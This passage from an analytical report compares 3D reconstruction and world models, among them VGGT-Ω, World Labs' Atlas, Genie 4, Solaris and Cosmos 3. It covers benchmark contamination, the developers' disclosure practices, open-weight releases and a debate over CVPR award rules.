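| 7-Scenes | 29.6 → 27.4 | 83.1 → 82.4 | 94.6 → 93.7 | 58 → 60 |
| NRGBD | 89.7 → 90.1 | 98.8 → 98.9 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 10 → 11 |
| ETH3D | 49.8 → 51.5 | 88.5 → 88.9 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 12 → 12 |
| DyCheck | 38.4 → 35.9 | 87.3 → 86.5 | 98.4 → 97.9 | 38 → 39 |
| Sintel | 35.3 → 35.5 | 73.0 → 73.4 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 97 → 94 |
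| TUM-Dynamic | 30.2 → 30.0 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 97.4 → 97.7 | 41 → 40 |

Of the 24 scores, 10 got worse, 11 got better and three stayed the same. The losses are concentrated in 7-Scenes and DyCheck, where all four scores got worse, while all four improved on Sintel. If contamination had inflated every score, a clean model should have done worse almost everywhere.

This pattern would fit contamination that mostly involved scenes from 7-Scenes and DyCheck, but it doesn't prove it. The new model comes from a separate training run, and two runs of the same recipe never give exactly the same model. It also appears to use smaller images. Lower resolution alone would probably have hurt results on more than two benchmarks, though it could have hurt some more than others. To isolate the effect of contamination, the developers would need to train several clean and several contaminated models at the same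 resolution.

The changes are small, but some affect how VGGT-Ω ranks against competing methods. The one-billion-parameter model tied with Depth Anything 3 for depth error on NRGBD in the CVPR version, but was slightly behind it in the October version. On 7-Scenes, the older method MegaSaM now has 93.8% of depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, compared with 93.7% for VGGT-Ω. Wang and colleagues also removed NRGBD from a sentence listing datasets on which their models had lowered the error further.

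#### The larger model

The 10-billion-parameter VGGT-Ω has the same scores in both versions of the paper, including its most prominent result, a 77% improvement on the strict camera score for Sintel. The August notice concerned the released one-billion-parameter model, and the larger one is not available for download. The larger model's layers are four times as wide, so it could not have loaded the smaller model's weights directly. It could still have been trained on the same contaminated data, and the unchanged scores don't show whether it was.

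This changes the estimate of how a 10-billion-parameter VGGT-Ω would do against Atlas. World Labs almost certainly tested the May checkpoint, so the improvement from the smaller to the larger model should be calculated from the original scores. That raises the larger model's estimated error to 39.0 on 7-Scenes and 7.4 on NRGBD, and leaves it at 8.6 on ETH3D. Atlas's errors were 37.8, 6.5 and 9.3. The models would still be close, but Atlas would now be slightly ahead on 7-Scenes and NRGBD.

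### What would change in World Labs' chart

Only 7-Scenes, NRGBD and ETH3D appear in both World Labs' test and the developers' before-and-after results. If VGGT-Ω's errors in World Labs' test rose by the same percentages, they would change as follows:

| Dataset | VGGT-Ω, as World Labs measured it | VGGT-Ω, adjusted | Range allowed by rounding | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Scenes | 45.2 | 46.8 | 46.0 to 47.6 | 37.8 |
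| NRGBD | 10.5 | 11.6 | 10.5 to 12.7 | 6.5 |
| ETH3D | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 to 12.4 | 9.3 |

The adjustment assumes that point maps respond to retraining as depth maps do. The ranges are wide because the paper rounds its errors to three decimal places. On NRGBD, a change from 0.010 to 0.011 could be an increase of almost nothing or of more than 20%. Even so, Atlas leads on all three datasets throughout these ranges. VGGT-Ω's average over all seven datasets would rise from 36.4 to about 36.8 if the other four stayed the same.

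The developers did not report results for the other four datasets (DTU, KITTI, Tanks and Temples, and ScanNet). On 7-Scenes, VGGT-Ω's error rose by 1.7% to 5.2%. The top of that range is just short of the 5.5% increase that would erase its win over Atlas on Tanks and Temples. On ETH3D, which like Tanks and Temples includes large buildings, the rounded error did not increase. Contamination could therefore explain Atlas's one loss, but the available results only weakly support this.

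The issue with ScanNet and KITTI is unrelated to the ancestor checkpoint. The developers openly list the ScanNet series and Virtual KITTI among their training data. Virtual KITTI contains computer-generated copies of some of KITTI's streets.

World Labs could settle the matter by running the retrained checkpoint on its own test scenes. This would take little computing power. According to Facebook Research, the May model needs less than 7 gigabytes of memory for ten images, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can provide.

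### VGGT-Ω on new scenes

Other researchers have since compared VGGT-Ω with its rivals, in one case on newly made scenes. *HABI-12K* (2026) introduced computer-generated interiors in November, months after the May checkpoint. VGGT-Ω had the lowest depth error of nine methods at every number of input images, with an AbsRel of 0.042 for 16 images, and its camera estimates were also the most accurate. Unless the new interiors reuse older 3D material, neither VGGT-Ω checkpoint can have trained on them, so contamination alone does not explain the model's strength indoors.

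*SpatialArena* (2026), a broader comparison from the same month, reported more mixed results. VGGT-Ω scored 96.5 for estimating depth in video, against 91.9 for Pi3X, and scored highest for recovering camera positions from a set of images. It came fourth in multi-view reconstruction, the task closest to World Labs' test. Researchers using these rankings should first check which VGGT-Ω checkpoint produced them, especially where the scenes come from older public datasets.

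These comparisons don't include Atlas, which would need to run on the same new scenes. HABI-12K would be a good test because its rooms have exact reference distances and are too recent to have been in the training data for the Atlas model that World Labs tested in September.

### Whether World Labs updated its results

As of late November, World Labs had listed no posts with a correction or new benchmark results. The company may have edited the launch post, since an edit would not appear in that list, but it did not announce a change.

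The retrained checkpoint had been available for exactly three months by the time of World Labs' December technical report, so it was a natural choice for the report. However, World Labs does not identify a VGGT-Ω checkpoint in the abstract or introduction.

Readers of the full results can look for the name VGGT-Omega-1B-416-Reproduction, or at least a September date. If World Labs used the same protocol as before and VGGT-Ω's errors match the September chart to the decimal, the company probably reused the May results. If the errors differ, Tanks and Temples is the first score to check, because Atlas lost there in September and would win only if a clean VGGT-Ω had an error above 42.4.

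## World models released without weights

Most companies that sell access to world models withhold the weights, the parameter count and the sources of the training data, as World Labs did in September. Google DeepMind, Runway and the Chinese company Alibaba have all launched models this way. They differ more in what they publish. Google gives a price and a list of known weaknesses for its latest model, and Runway released a short paper that includes the size of its user study. Atlas launched with none of these, although World Labs has since described its model's internals in more detail than the other three companies have.

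### Google DeepMind: Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind has made its recent Genie models much more accessible without explaining much more about how they work. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, described Genie 2 as "New research (so nothing we can play with)". Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It generates a world in real time, at 720p and 24 frames a second, as the user moves through it. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*, only a select group of researchers and creatives could use it at first. Google later opened it to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan through *Project Genie*, which it called an "experimental research prototype".

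Google DeepMind also presented Genie 3 in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Keynotes aren't peer reviewed as conference papers are.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next model on October 27, 2026, again for trusted testers only. AI Ultra subscribers got access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access a day later, 23 days after the first announcement (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). World Labs took 72 days to bring Atlas to the same point.

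Genie 4 also has a public price. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), put video output at $17.50 per million tokens, or about $6.05 a minute. At that price, 100 one-minute trials would cost about $605. Google has no free tier for developers, and its lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a day, so the trials would take two days if each one counted as a single request. World Labs' public prices cover only Marble, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of running the same trials on Atlas.

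Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists six weaknesses. For example, objects can shift or disappear over time, and text is often legible only if the user included it in the scene description. The list covers part of what a model card would contain. Google DeepMind also mentions "rigorous" internal safety evaluations but gives no results. Google publishes model cards for comparable products, such as the *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) for an image generator, but there appears to be none for Genie 4. There is probably no technical report either, since *Zing-1.0* (2026), a November paper on another playable world model, cites only the launch post for Genie 4.

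A report would clarify even basic facts, such as how long a Genie world lasts. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the new model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's page gives a limit of about one minute of continuous interaction, and 凤凰网 reported that Google had extended sessions with the older Genie 3 to three minutes. These figures may measure different things, such as how long the model's memory of an object lasts and how long Google lets a session run. A paper would normally define the measure and plot how consistency declines with time.

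World Labs published numerical test results for Atlas, with separate reconstruction scores for seven datasets, while Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 has demonstrations but no benchmarks. Popular AI (2026) objected in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that the demonstrations do not show whether the model maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what should appear next. For example, a user might turn a corner in a castle, come back, and find an extra tower.

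### Runway: GWM-1 and Solaris

Runway, an American company best known for AI video, launched its first world model, GWM-1, in December 2025. It withheld details similar to those missing from the Atlas launch. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, listed the parameter count, training data and methods, pricing, release dates and performance metrics as undisclosed. Runway did disclose that it had made each version of GWM-1 by further training its Gen-4.5 video model on specialized data.

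Runway's next launch was Solaris, a model it announced on August 31, 2026, in *Introducing Solaris* (2026). It released a paper the following day, when World Labs introduced Atlas. Solaris generates the screen of an app or website frame by frame as the user clicks and drags. In a virtual shop, for instance, the user can drag a shirt from a rack onto a picture of themselves. A separate language model decides what each action should do, and Solaris draws the result.

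In *Solaris*, Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026) describe how they made Gen-4.5 fast enough for this. They first trained it to generate frames in order, each based only on earlier ones. They then used distillation to cut dozens of denoising steps to a few. Finally, they trained the fast model on its own output so that it could handle its own errors. Atlas has the same problem of small errors building up along a camera path.

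The paper also has a section on limitations, which covers unstable text, long sessions and poor compatibility with screen readers. But it gives no parameter count and does not identify the training data. Runway announced no price, offered early access through a request form, and referred to "key partners" without naming them.

#### A user study with a sample size

Runway tested Solaris with a preference study, as World Labs did with Atlas. It gave Solaris and a language model, Claude Opus 5, the same starting image and request. Solaris generated the response as video, while Claude wrote code for an interface. Runway showed both results to 250 participants across 30 examples and collected nearly 7,500 judgments. Participants said Solaris followed the instruction better 62% of the time and the coded interface did 25% of the time, and they rated the two as equivalent 13% of the time. They judged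 Solaris's behavior more natural 72% of the time and the coded interface's 21%.

In its blog post, Runway gives slightly lower figures, such as 61% and 24% for the first question. All the percentages for that question add up to only 98, so Runway probably dropped the decimals instead of rounding.

Because Runway published the numbers of participants and examples, readers can check how precise the result is. With 250 participants and 30 examples, almost everyone must have judged almost every example to produce 7,500 judgments. In the earlier formula for votes on the same pair of videos, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, m is therefore 250. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 125.5, and the 7,500 judgments carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The margin of error on the 62% would be around 12 points. Solaris would still be clearly ahead, but the result is much less precise than it would be with 7,500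 independent votes. World Labs did not publish the figures needed to make this calculation for Atlas.

The choice of tasks may have favored Solaris, much as the input format may have favored Atlas. One task was to pan the camera from a lighthouse balcony down to the waves. A video model can invent the waves, but a coder working from a single flat picture has no image of them to show. Solaris would probably have lost on tasks such as filling in a form or comparing two prices, because it has trouble with text. Runway included no other world model in the study, so the result doesn't show how Solaris ranks among its direct competitors.

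In a second test, Runway asked language models to rebuild 30 interfaces from screenshots and measured how much detail they lost. It did not score Solaris on this test. Runway argued instead that Solaris preserves everything in the first frame because it starts from the image itself. This is true by construction, but keeping the details intact through the next thousand frames is harder.

Runway has continued to launch models at the preview stage. Its *Our Research* lists GWM Worlds 2, which adds generated sound to interactive worlds, as a research preview from September 3, two days after the Atlas launch.

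### Alibaba: Happy Oyster

Alibaba launched Happy Oyster, a world model for making games and interactive video, on April 16, 2026. Users can change the scene by adding prompts while the model is generating it. Longport's *Alibaba Unveils 3D World Model Happy Oyster* reported that the product was in limited early access and came from the team behind the video model Happy Horse. Atlas later beat Happy Horse in 86% of votes.

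Alibaba seems to have published no technical report on Happy Oyster. *Zing-1.0* cites only the April announcement. *Code World Model* (August 2026) cites documentation from a company called Reactor, which credits the model to Alibaba's cloud service. Such documentation normally explains how to use a model, but a researcher would need much more to understand why it performs well.

But outsiders were able to test it fairly soon. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark published in May, included Happy Oyster through its official web interface, along with Genie 3. In June, *WorldRoamBench* (2026) tested both as black boxes, with access only to their inputs and outputs. It gave every model the same keyboard commands and used fixed rules to convert them into the format each model accepts. This is fairer than the Atlas camera test, where the rivals received a description in words.

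Outside benchmarks can also reveal weaknesses that a developer might leave off its own chart. *WorldRoamBench* ranked the open model LingBot-World third for following commands in first-person scenes but tenth for memory. A customer who wants players to be able to return to a room would care more about the memory ranking.

Black-box tests can't explain why one model beats another, though, and access doesn't guarantee a neutral test. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) compares LingBot-World 2.0 with Happy Oyster and Genie 3, and reports that it matched or exceeded the visual quality of the best closed models. As with Atlas, the winning model's developer ran the comparison.

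### World Labs' own earlier launches

World Labs released Atlas on much the same schedule as Marble. According to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model* (2025), Marble spent two months in limited beta before its public launch on November 12, 2025. Atlas came out exactly a year later, on November 12, 2026, after a little over two months in early access. The September post therefore fits the company's habit of showing a model before selling it, and the missing release date was not unusual for that stage.

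The price is a clearer departure. On the day Marble opened to the public, World Labs offered a free plan and three paid ones:

| Marble plan | Monthly price | Worlds included | Price per world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 4 | $0 |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | $1.67 |
| Pro | $35 | 25 | $1.40 |
| Max | $95 | 75 | $1.27 |

The last column is accurate only if a customer uses the whole allowance. When Atlas reached the same stage a year later, World Labs put no figure on its home page, though customers may see one after signing up.

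World Labs was also more open when it launched the World API, which lets other companies build Marble into their software. Developers could start using it the day it was announced, January 21, 2026, and could see prices on the company's platform. World Labs named several users, including Escape.ai, which was turning 2D films into spaces that viewers can explore, and the robotics company Lightwheel, which was working with World Labs on testing robots in many generated environments. World Labs named no partners for Atlas.

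These firms had been able to use a model that was already on sale, so World Labs could name them in January more easily than it could name companies that had just begun trying Atlas. That excuse was weaker by November, when the early partners had had the model for ten weeks.

World Labs introduced another earlier model, RTFM, in October 2025 as a research preview of video generated in real time. Unlike Marble, RTFM does not appear to have become a product. World Labs lists no later post announcing one, and Frameboy now does a similar job using Atlas. The same list includes no technical report for RTFM or Marble, so the December report on Atlas may be the company's biggest change in practice, toward more disclosure.

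### Why developers hold back

Developers can withhold access to a model, its weights or information about it, and a good reason for withholding one may be a poor reason for withholding another. Safety is the clearest example. Google DeepMind said that a limited preview of Genie 3 would help it identify risks. It gave a similar reason for starting Genie 4 with trusted testers, since the model combines realistic images with real-time generation. This is a sensible reason to delay access. A fake video of a real street could mislead people, and testers might find ways of making one that the company had not considered.

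Google DeepMind may also be withholding the weights for safety, although its Genie 4 page does not give this reason. All video and audio from Genie 4 carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Someone running the model on their own computer might be able to skip the step that adds the watermark.

Safety is much less convincing as a reason for withholding information. It's hard to see how a parameter count or the number of raters in a study would help anyone make a harmful video. Google also described the limitations of its image generator Imagen 4 in a model card without releasing the weights.

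Developers also say their products are unfinished. Google calls Genie 4 an early technology, and Runway says it is working with partners to launch Solaris publicly. This explains a missing price or release date fairly well, since a company may not yet know what the final version will cost to run. But an unfinished product also has more weaknesses, which is a reason to publish a list of them. Google and Runway each published one, but World Labs did not when it launched Atlas.

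Computing costs may be a reason, but this is an inference. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations*, an Ars Technica article, suggested that Genie 3 must need a great deal of processing power. Google DeepMind had given no details, but the article said "the fact that you can't use it says volumes." Genie 4's price has since made this more believable. If 10,000 people each explored a free demo for five minutes, it would cost about $302,500 at Google's API rate. Google's own costs may be much lower, but a small company could still struggle to pay for such a demo.

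Competition is probably the main reason for secrecy about size and training data, but this is also an inference, because none of the four companies gives it as a reason in its launch material. A rival that knew a model's size and data mix could skip many expensive experiments. A list of sources might also invite copyright claims. Alibaba had competitors in mind. Ding, in *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with new AI model for 3D video*, described Happy Oyster as a challenge to Tencent from a company looking to make money from AI.

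Competing companies still publish some of their work. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* (2026) noted that Tencent open-sourced its HY-World 2.0 model the day Happy Oyster came out. Runway published its three-stage recipe for Solaris but not the data, and the opening sections of World Labs' December report follow the same pattern. Companies apparently consider the data more valuable, or more legally sensitive, than the general design.

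World Labs disclosed little at the September launch, most likely because it had not finished the report or the product. It published the report about three months later and promised the code and weights, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to keep the design secret. But this doesn't explain why it left out details of the two tests. World Labs must have known the number of raters and the text of the prompts when it drew the charts, and it could have added both in a paragraph.

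### The closed releases compared

A dash in this table means the sources discussed above give no information. The Atlas row covers the September launch and what World Labs has published since.

| Release | Paper or report | Model card | Size and training data | Price | Access | Named partners | Benchmarks, and who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Conference keynote | — | Undisclosed | Part of a subscription | Selected testers, then US subscribers | — | *WBench*, *WorldRoamBench* and the LingBot-World team |
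| Genie 4, October 2026 | None known | None known, but six weaknesses listed | Undisclosed | About $6.05 a minute | Trusted testers, then subscribers and API within 23 days | None | None from Google DeepMind |
| GWM-1, December 2025 | — | — | Undisclosed, but based on Gen-4.5 | None at launch | Promised within weeks | — | None at launch |
| Solaris, August 2026 | Short paper | None known, but limitations in the paper | Undisclosed, but based on Gen-4.5 | None | By request | None | Two tests, by Runway |
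| Happy Oyster, April 2026 | None known | — | Undisclosed | — | Limited early access, with a web interface | — | *WBench*, *WorldRoamBench* and the LingBot-World team |
| RTFM, October 2025 | None listed | — | — | — | Research preview | — | — |
| Marble, November 2025 | None listed | — | — | Free to $95 a month | Limited beta, then public after two months | — | — |
| World API, January 2026 | None listed | — | Uses Marble | On the company's platform | Open on the day of announcement | Escape.ai, Lightwheel and others | — |
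| Atlas, September 2026 | Technical report in December | None | 14 billion parameters, data sources undisclosed | None on the home page | Select partners, then public after 72 days | None | Two tests at launch and more in December, all by World Labs |

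## World models released with papers, code and weights

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is probably the most complete open release of 2026. It came with trained weights, training code, a long technical report and part of its training data. Tencent, Meta and Robbyant (a robotics company within China's Ant Group) have also published world models that anyone can download. These developers mostly run their own comparisons and choose their own baselines, as World Labs did, but outsiders can rerun the models and have tested open world models far more often than closed ones. The largest gap in these releases is training data, most of which NVIDIA and Robbyant kept private.

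### What the companies published, and when

NVIDIA (2026) launched Cosmos 3 on June 1 as a "fully open" model for robots, vehicles and other machines. It can interpret images and text, and generate video, sound and robot actions. NVIDIA released two sizes, Nano and Super, along with training scripts, deployment tools and datasets. According to the technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nano has 16 billion parameters and Super has 64 billion, with a 4-billion-parameter version to follow. The license, OpenMDW-1.1, lets other companies train the model further on their own data. NVIDIA argues that robotics teams need this further training because a general model has not been trained on data from their robot.

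The report also contains enough detail to estimate training compute, which is not yet possible for Atlas. NVIDIA pretrained Super's generator on 17.86 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of its GB200 chips. Each token passes through about 32 billion parameters, so the 6 × N × D rule (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

A second estimate comes from the training speeds in the report. Each chip processed about 7.57 million image and video tokens an hour while performing 673 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training would take about 2.4 million chip-hours, or 48 days on 2,048 chips, and 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The second estimate is probably higher because the simple rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, which is large for long videos. It is still rough because NVIDIA measured the speed on a bigger group of chips, but the two estimates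 agree to within a factor of two.

"Fully open" is too strong a description of the data. NVIDIA used 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips in pretraining, and describes their origin only as "diverse data sources". It also trained the model on 61,300 hours of video paired with records of movement. Of these, 41,300 hours come from a proprietary collection of footage of people working with their hands, and another 10,000 from NVIDIA's own driving logs. NVIDIA named the public robotics datasets it used and released five sets of computer-generated training videos.

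Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026) turns text, photographs or video into meshes and Gaussian splats, which makes it closer to Atlas than most open world models are. On April 16, Tencent published a technical report, part of the code, and the weights of the component that reconstructs scenes from photographs. It released the panorama generator on May 11 and the remaining code and weights needed to generate a complete world on May 18.

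The reconstruction component has about 1.2 billion parameters, and the two panorama generators have about 425 million and 80 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the larger generator alone take 160 gigabytes, so few people could run it at home. *Hy-Nomas* (October 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter world model that users direct with free-form text. Its name suggests that it also comes from Tencent, but it is unclear whether its weights are public.

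Robbyant (2026) announced what it called the open-source release of LingBot-World 2.0 on July 9. The model generates a video world that responds to a player's commands. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* describes a 14-billion-parameter version, the same size as Atlas, and a smaller one with 1.3 billion. The model page has a download link only for the fast 14-billion-parameter version and marks the slower version it is based on "TODO". The license also forbids commercial use, so the model is not open source by the usual definition.

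Meta's V-JEPA models predict a learned summary of a video instead of its pixels, so they can help a robot anticipate what will happen but cannot generate video. Meta released the code and weights of V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The newest version, from March 2026, includes models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, plus smaller ones, according to a summary of the paper *V-JEPA 2.1*.

Users of the V-JEPA releases also need to check the licenses for the code and the weights separately. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the V-JEPA 2 code under the MIT license, which permits commercial use. *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-L*, an outside model adapted from the newer weights, carries a non-commercial license inherited from Meta's checkpoint.

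### What outsiders can do with each part

#### Papers

A paper lets readers find limits that a launch announcement leaves out. Robbyant advertises LingBot-World 2.0 as running for an hour at 720p and 60 frames a second. Its paper, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, explains that a separate program enlarges the model's frames and inserts extra ones between them, so the world model doesn't generate all 60 frames itself.

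Robbyant also acknowledges that the model lacks long-term memory. If a player returns to a castle that has dropped out of the model's context, the model tends to generate a new one.

Published numbers allow simple arithmetic checks too. Tencent's page has a table on reconstructing scenes from one generated view. Precision (P) is the share of generated points that lie close to a real surface, and recall (R) is the share of the real surface that the model covers. The F1 score combines them:

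F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 can never exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over several scenes. On Tanks and Temples, Tencent reports a precision of 33.59 and a recall of 35.34 for a rival model, SEVA. These average 34.47, but the reported F1 is 36.73. For a faster version of its own model, Tencent reports 40.41 and 44.41, which average 42.41, but an F1 of 43.16. Unless the columns cover different scenes or use different thresholds, at least one number in each row is wrong. An outsider with the weights and the same test scenes could find out which.

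#### Hosted access

People can test a model's output through an API or web demo, but the hosted system may differ from the one in the paper. Robbyant warns that the two public platforms running LingBot-World 2.0 lack some functions. It invited people to see the full version at a conference in Shanghai, and it does not plan to release its own deployment code.

Robbyant's published example generates 361 frames at 480p on eight graphics chips, while an hour of video at 60 frames a second has 216,000 frames. Users can request a longer video, and Robbyant refers them to other companies' deployment software. But if they can't reproduce the advertised hour, the cause could be that software rather than the model.

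#### Weights

Outsiders who have the weights can run the same model repeatedly, change it and compare it with others. *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B/16 384*, by apiantonio, repackages one of Meta's models for a popular software library and documents a numerical comparison with the original. The developer of the non-commercial adaptation mentioned above trained several of the model's layers to match the brain activity of four people watching a television series. Neither project would have been possible through an API that returns only finished results.

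Open weights also lead to more independent testing. *WorldRoamBench* compares seven benchmarks for interactive world models, including itself. All seven include open models, but only two include closed models, with two each. The number of benchmarks is growing quickly. *LongWM-Bench*, a November 2026 paper on keeping worlds consistent over long sessions, cites at least five other benchmarks from the same year.

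Outside testers can have a stake in the results. Alibaba employees led the work on *WorldRoamBench*, and Alibaba's Happy Oyster is one of the closed models it tests. If Robbyant doubts its model's score, it can repeat the run, and other researchers can do the same with the released weights without asking either company.

#### Training data

Checking for contamination requires the training data, or at least searchable lists of its contents like those VGGT-Ω provides for part of its data. Outsiders can search Cosmos 3's released synthetic videos and named robotics datasets for test scenes, but not the hundreds of millions of images and clips from unnamed sources.

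Even a full list of NVIDIA's training data would leave out the data used to train Qwen3-VL, the Alibaba model whose weights Nano and Super started from. Any test material that Qwen3-VL learned could carry over to them. World Labs trained Atlas from scratch, so a complete list of its data would show more about whether Atlas was trained on test material.

Even a partial description is useful. For example, NVIDIA discloses that it trained the part of Cosmos 3 that interprets images and text on 13,500 human answers about generated videos. The answers came from the same human-evaluation program that NVIDIA uses to score the model. This overlap probably did little to improve the generated videos, since the answers concern finished clips, but the disclosure lets readers take it into account.

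### NVIDIA's camera-following test

NVIDIA tested whether Cosmos 3 follows a given camera path, much as World Labs did with Atlas. It compared Cosmos 3 with two open rivals, LingBot-World 1.0 and Tencent's HY-World 1.5. Both accept camera positions as input, so NVIDIA did not have to describe the path in words. NVIDIA also measured the errors instead of asking people to vote.

The test used 100 real video clips, each five seconds long. NVIDIA estimated the camera's path in each clip with Depth Anything 3. Each model then generated a video from a starting image and that path. NVIDIA used Depth Anything 3 again to estimate the camera's path in the generated video, and compared the two paths.

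The rotation and movement errors in this table measure how much the camera's motion from one frame to the next differs from the intended motion. The path error measures how far the camera is from its intended position over the whole clip. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Rotation error (degrees) | Movement error (meters) | Path error (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.142 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
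| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.147 | 0.029 | 1.24 |
| Super, without general action training | 0.293 | 0.036 | 1.82 |
| Nano, without general action training | 0.172 | 0.034 | 1.61 |
| LingBot-World 1.0 | 0.299 | 0.057 | 2.88 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.377 | 0.042 | 1.39 |

Super had about half of LingBot-World's rotation error and about a third of its path error. The two middle rows are for versions of Super that NVIDIA trained without a stage in which the model learns from many kinds of movement, including driving and robot arms. These versions had barely less rotation error than LingBot-World, and both had a larger path error than HY-World 1.5. Most of Super's advantage in rotation therefore seems to come from that training stage. World Labs published no comparison of this kind for the Atlas camera test.

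#### Distance and the choice of measuring tool

The path error depends partly on how each model interprets distance. If a model follows the right direction but multiplies every distance by k, then

path error = |k − 1| × average distance from the start

If the camera should move steadily forward for 4 meters but a model moves it only half as far, in exactly the right direction, the gap between the two positions grows steadily from 0 to 2 meters. The path error is therefore 1 meter, as large as Super's average.

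*WorldRoamBench* calls such comparisons inherently unfair, because models move by very different amounts in response to the same command. It adjusts the length of the reference path to match how far each model moved. That makes sense for a game in which the player presses a key to walk forward, but if a director asks for 4 meters, stopping after 2 is a mistake, and NVIDIA's measure correctly counts it. The rotation scores avoid this problem, and Cosmos 3 leads on those too.

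The measuring tool, Depth Anything 3, could also favor Cosmos 3, because NVIDIA used it with another program to estimate the camera paths in 1.9 million training clips. If the tool tends to overestimate distances, Cosmos 3 may have learned to reproduce that error, which would raise its score on the test. Measuring the generated videos with an unrelated tool would show how much this affects the results.

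NVIDIA also gave its own models a short final round of training on camera motion, and it describes no such training for the rival models. The comparison fairly shows what a customer could achieve by adapting Cosmos 3, but it is less informative about how the models perform as downloaded.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly, because the 100 clips are internal to NVIDIA and the versions with extra camera training are not among the five checkpoints listed in the report. No one outside NVIDIA appears to have repeated it so far. Anyone with enough hardware could still run the public Cosmos 3 weights and both rivals on new clips, which would be more useful to a buyer than an exact repeat.

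### Other comparisons, and some outside rankings

The prompts in NVIDIA's image and video quality tests raise a similar question to those in the Atlas test. NVIDIA had Anthropic's Claude rewrite them in the structured format that Cosmos 3 had learned in training. For the sound test, NVIDIA mentions rewriting prompts only for its own models. A rival model might also have done better with prompts written in a style that suited it. But NVIDIA published rewriting instructions, so competitors can examine them and try their own version.

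NVIDIA's most informative human test uses up to 20 yes-or-no questions per video, such as whether an object keeps its shape. Two people answer each question, and a reviewer settles disagreements. Each model generates 500 videos from 100 prompts. Super scored 89.3 for video made from text, behind two closed models, Google's Veo 3.1 (91.3) and ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro (90.0). Real videos scored 93.6, which gives a realistic upper limit that the preference rates in World Labs' camera test don't provide. NVIDIA has also released the benchmark.

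World Labs may also have ranked models with different inputs together in its Atlas comparison. Tencent's reconstruction results are a good reason not to do this, because its model was much more accurate when it received more than photographs. At medium resolution, adding information that included camera positions and depth reduced the average accuracy error from 0.033 to 0.013 on 7-Scenes and from 0.039 to 0.013 on NRGBD. Camera positions alone would probably help less.

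Some of the rankings for Cosmos 3 come from outside NVIDIA. In late May, Artificial Analysis, a site where the public votes on pairs of outputs, ranked a specialized version first among open models and 22nd overall for turning images into silent video. The site publishes the number of votes and a margin of error for each score.

On May 30, a version of Nano ranked first on RoboArena, where volunteers compare robot-control models on real robots. It scored 1,870 points, 85 more than the runner-up, but had taken part in only 20 comparisons. The standard deviation was 122 points for its score and 43 for the runner-up's, so the uncertainty in the gap was √(122² + 43²) ≈ 129 points. The lead could easily have been luck, and NVIDIA expected more evaluations to follow.

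NVIDIA also reported that it could not reproduce the public image-to-video scores on PAIBench-G, a benchmark for video models. It therefore used a different AI judge for its own table and submitted its models to the public leaderboard separately. Super and Nano came first and second in both the table and the leaderboard.

### The dispute over best-paper awards at CVPR

The computer vision conference CVPR (2026) gave its top prize to *Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time*, which drew criticism for having no public code. Researchers disagreed that year about whether CVPR should require public code and weights for its best-paper awards.

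There is a good case for a release requirement for award-winning papers. An award encourages other researchers to build on a paper, and they can waste months trying to reproduce a result that depends on an unpublished detail. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment makes sense, but they can't rerun a model they don't have. The rule would also affect very few papers. CVPR honored five of the 4,089 it accepted in 2026, and the rest could still be published without a release.

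The main argument against a strict rule is that an award should go to the best idea, and a clear paper can be enough for others to rebuild the method. Some researchers cannot release their weights because their employer sells the model or because the training data includes private medical images. The rule would exclude them however good their work is. It might also make companies less willing to publish their methods, which would leave outsiders with less to examine.

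The rule would also be hard to define. HY-World 2.0 launched with a report, some code and some weights, but not enough to generate a complete world. Organizers would have to decide whether that counts, and whether to accept a promise of later release, such as the one World Labs has made for Atlas.

I think a narrower rule would be better. CVPR could require award candidates to publish their evaluation code and the outputs behind their main results. A company could do this without releasing its model, and other researchers could recalculate the scores and look for failures that don't show up in an average. They still couldn't test the model on new scenes, so public weights should count in a paper's favor.

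### Atlas beside the open releases

If World Labs releases only the code and weights it has promised, outsiders will still know less about Atlas's training data and compute than about Cosmos 3's. A dash in the table means the sources discussed here give no information.

| Release | Paper | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Code | Weights and license | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
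| Cosmos 3, June 2026 | Technical report | 16 and 64 billion | Amounts and types, most sources unnamed, five synthetic sets released | Token and chip counts | Training and deployment | Public, adaptation allowed | NVIDIA and public leaderboards |
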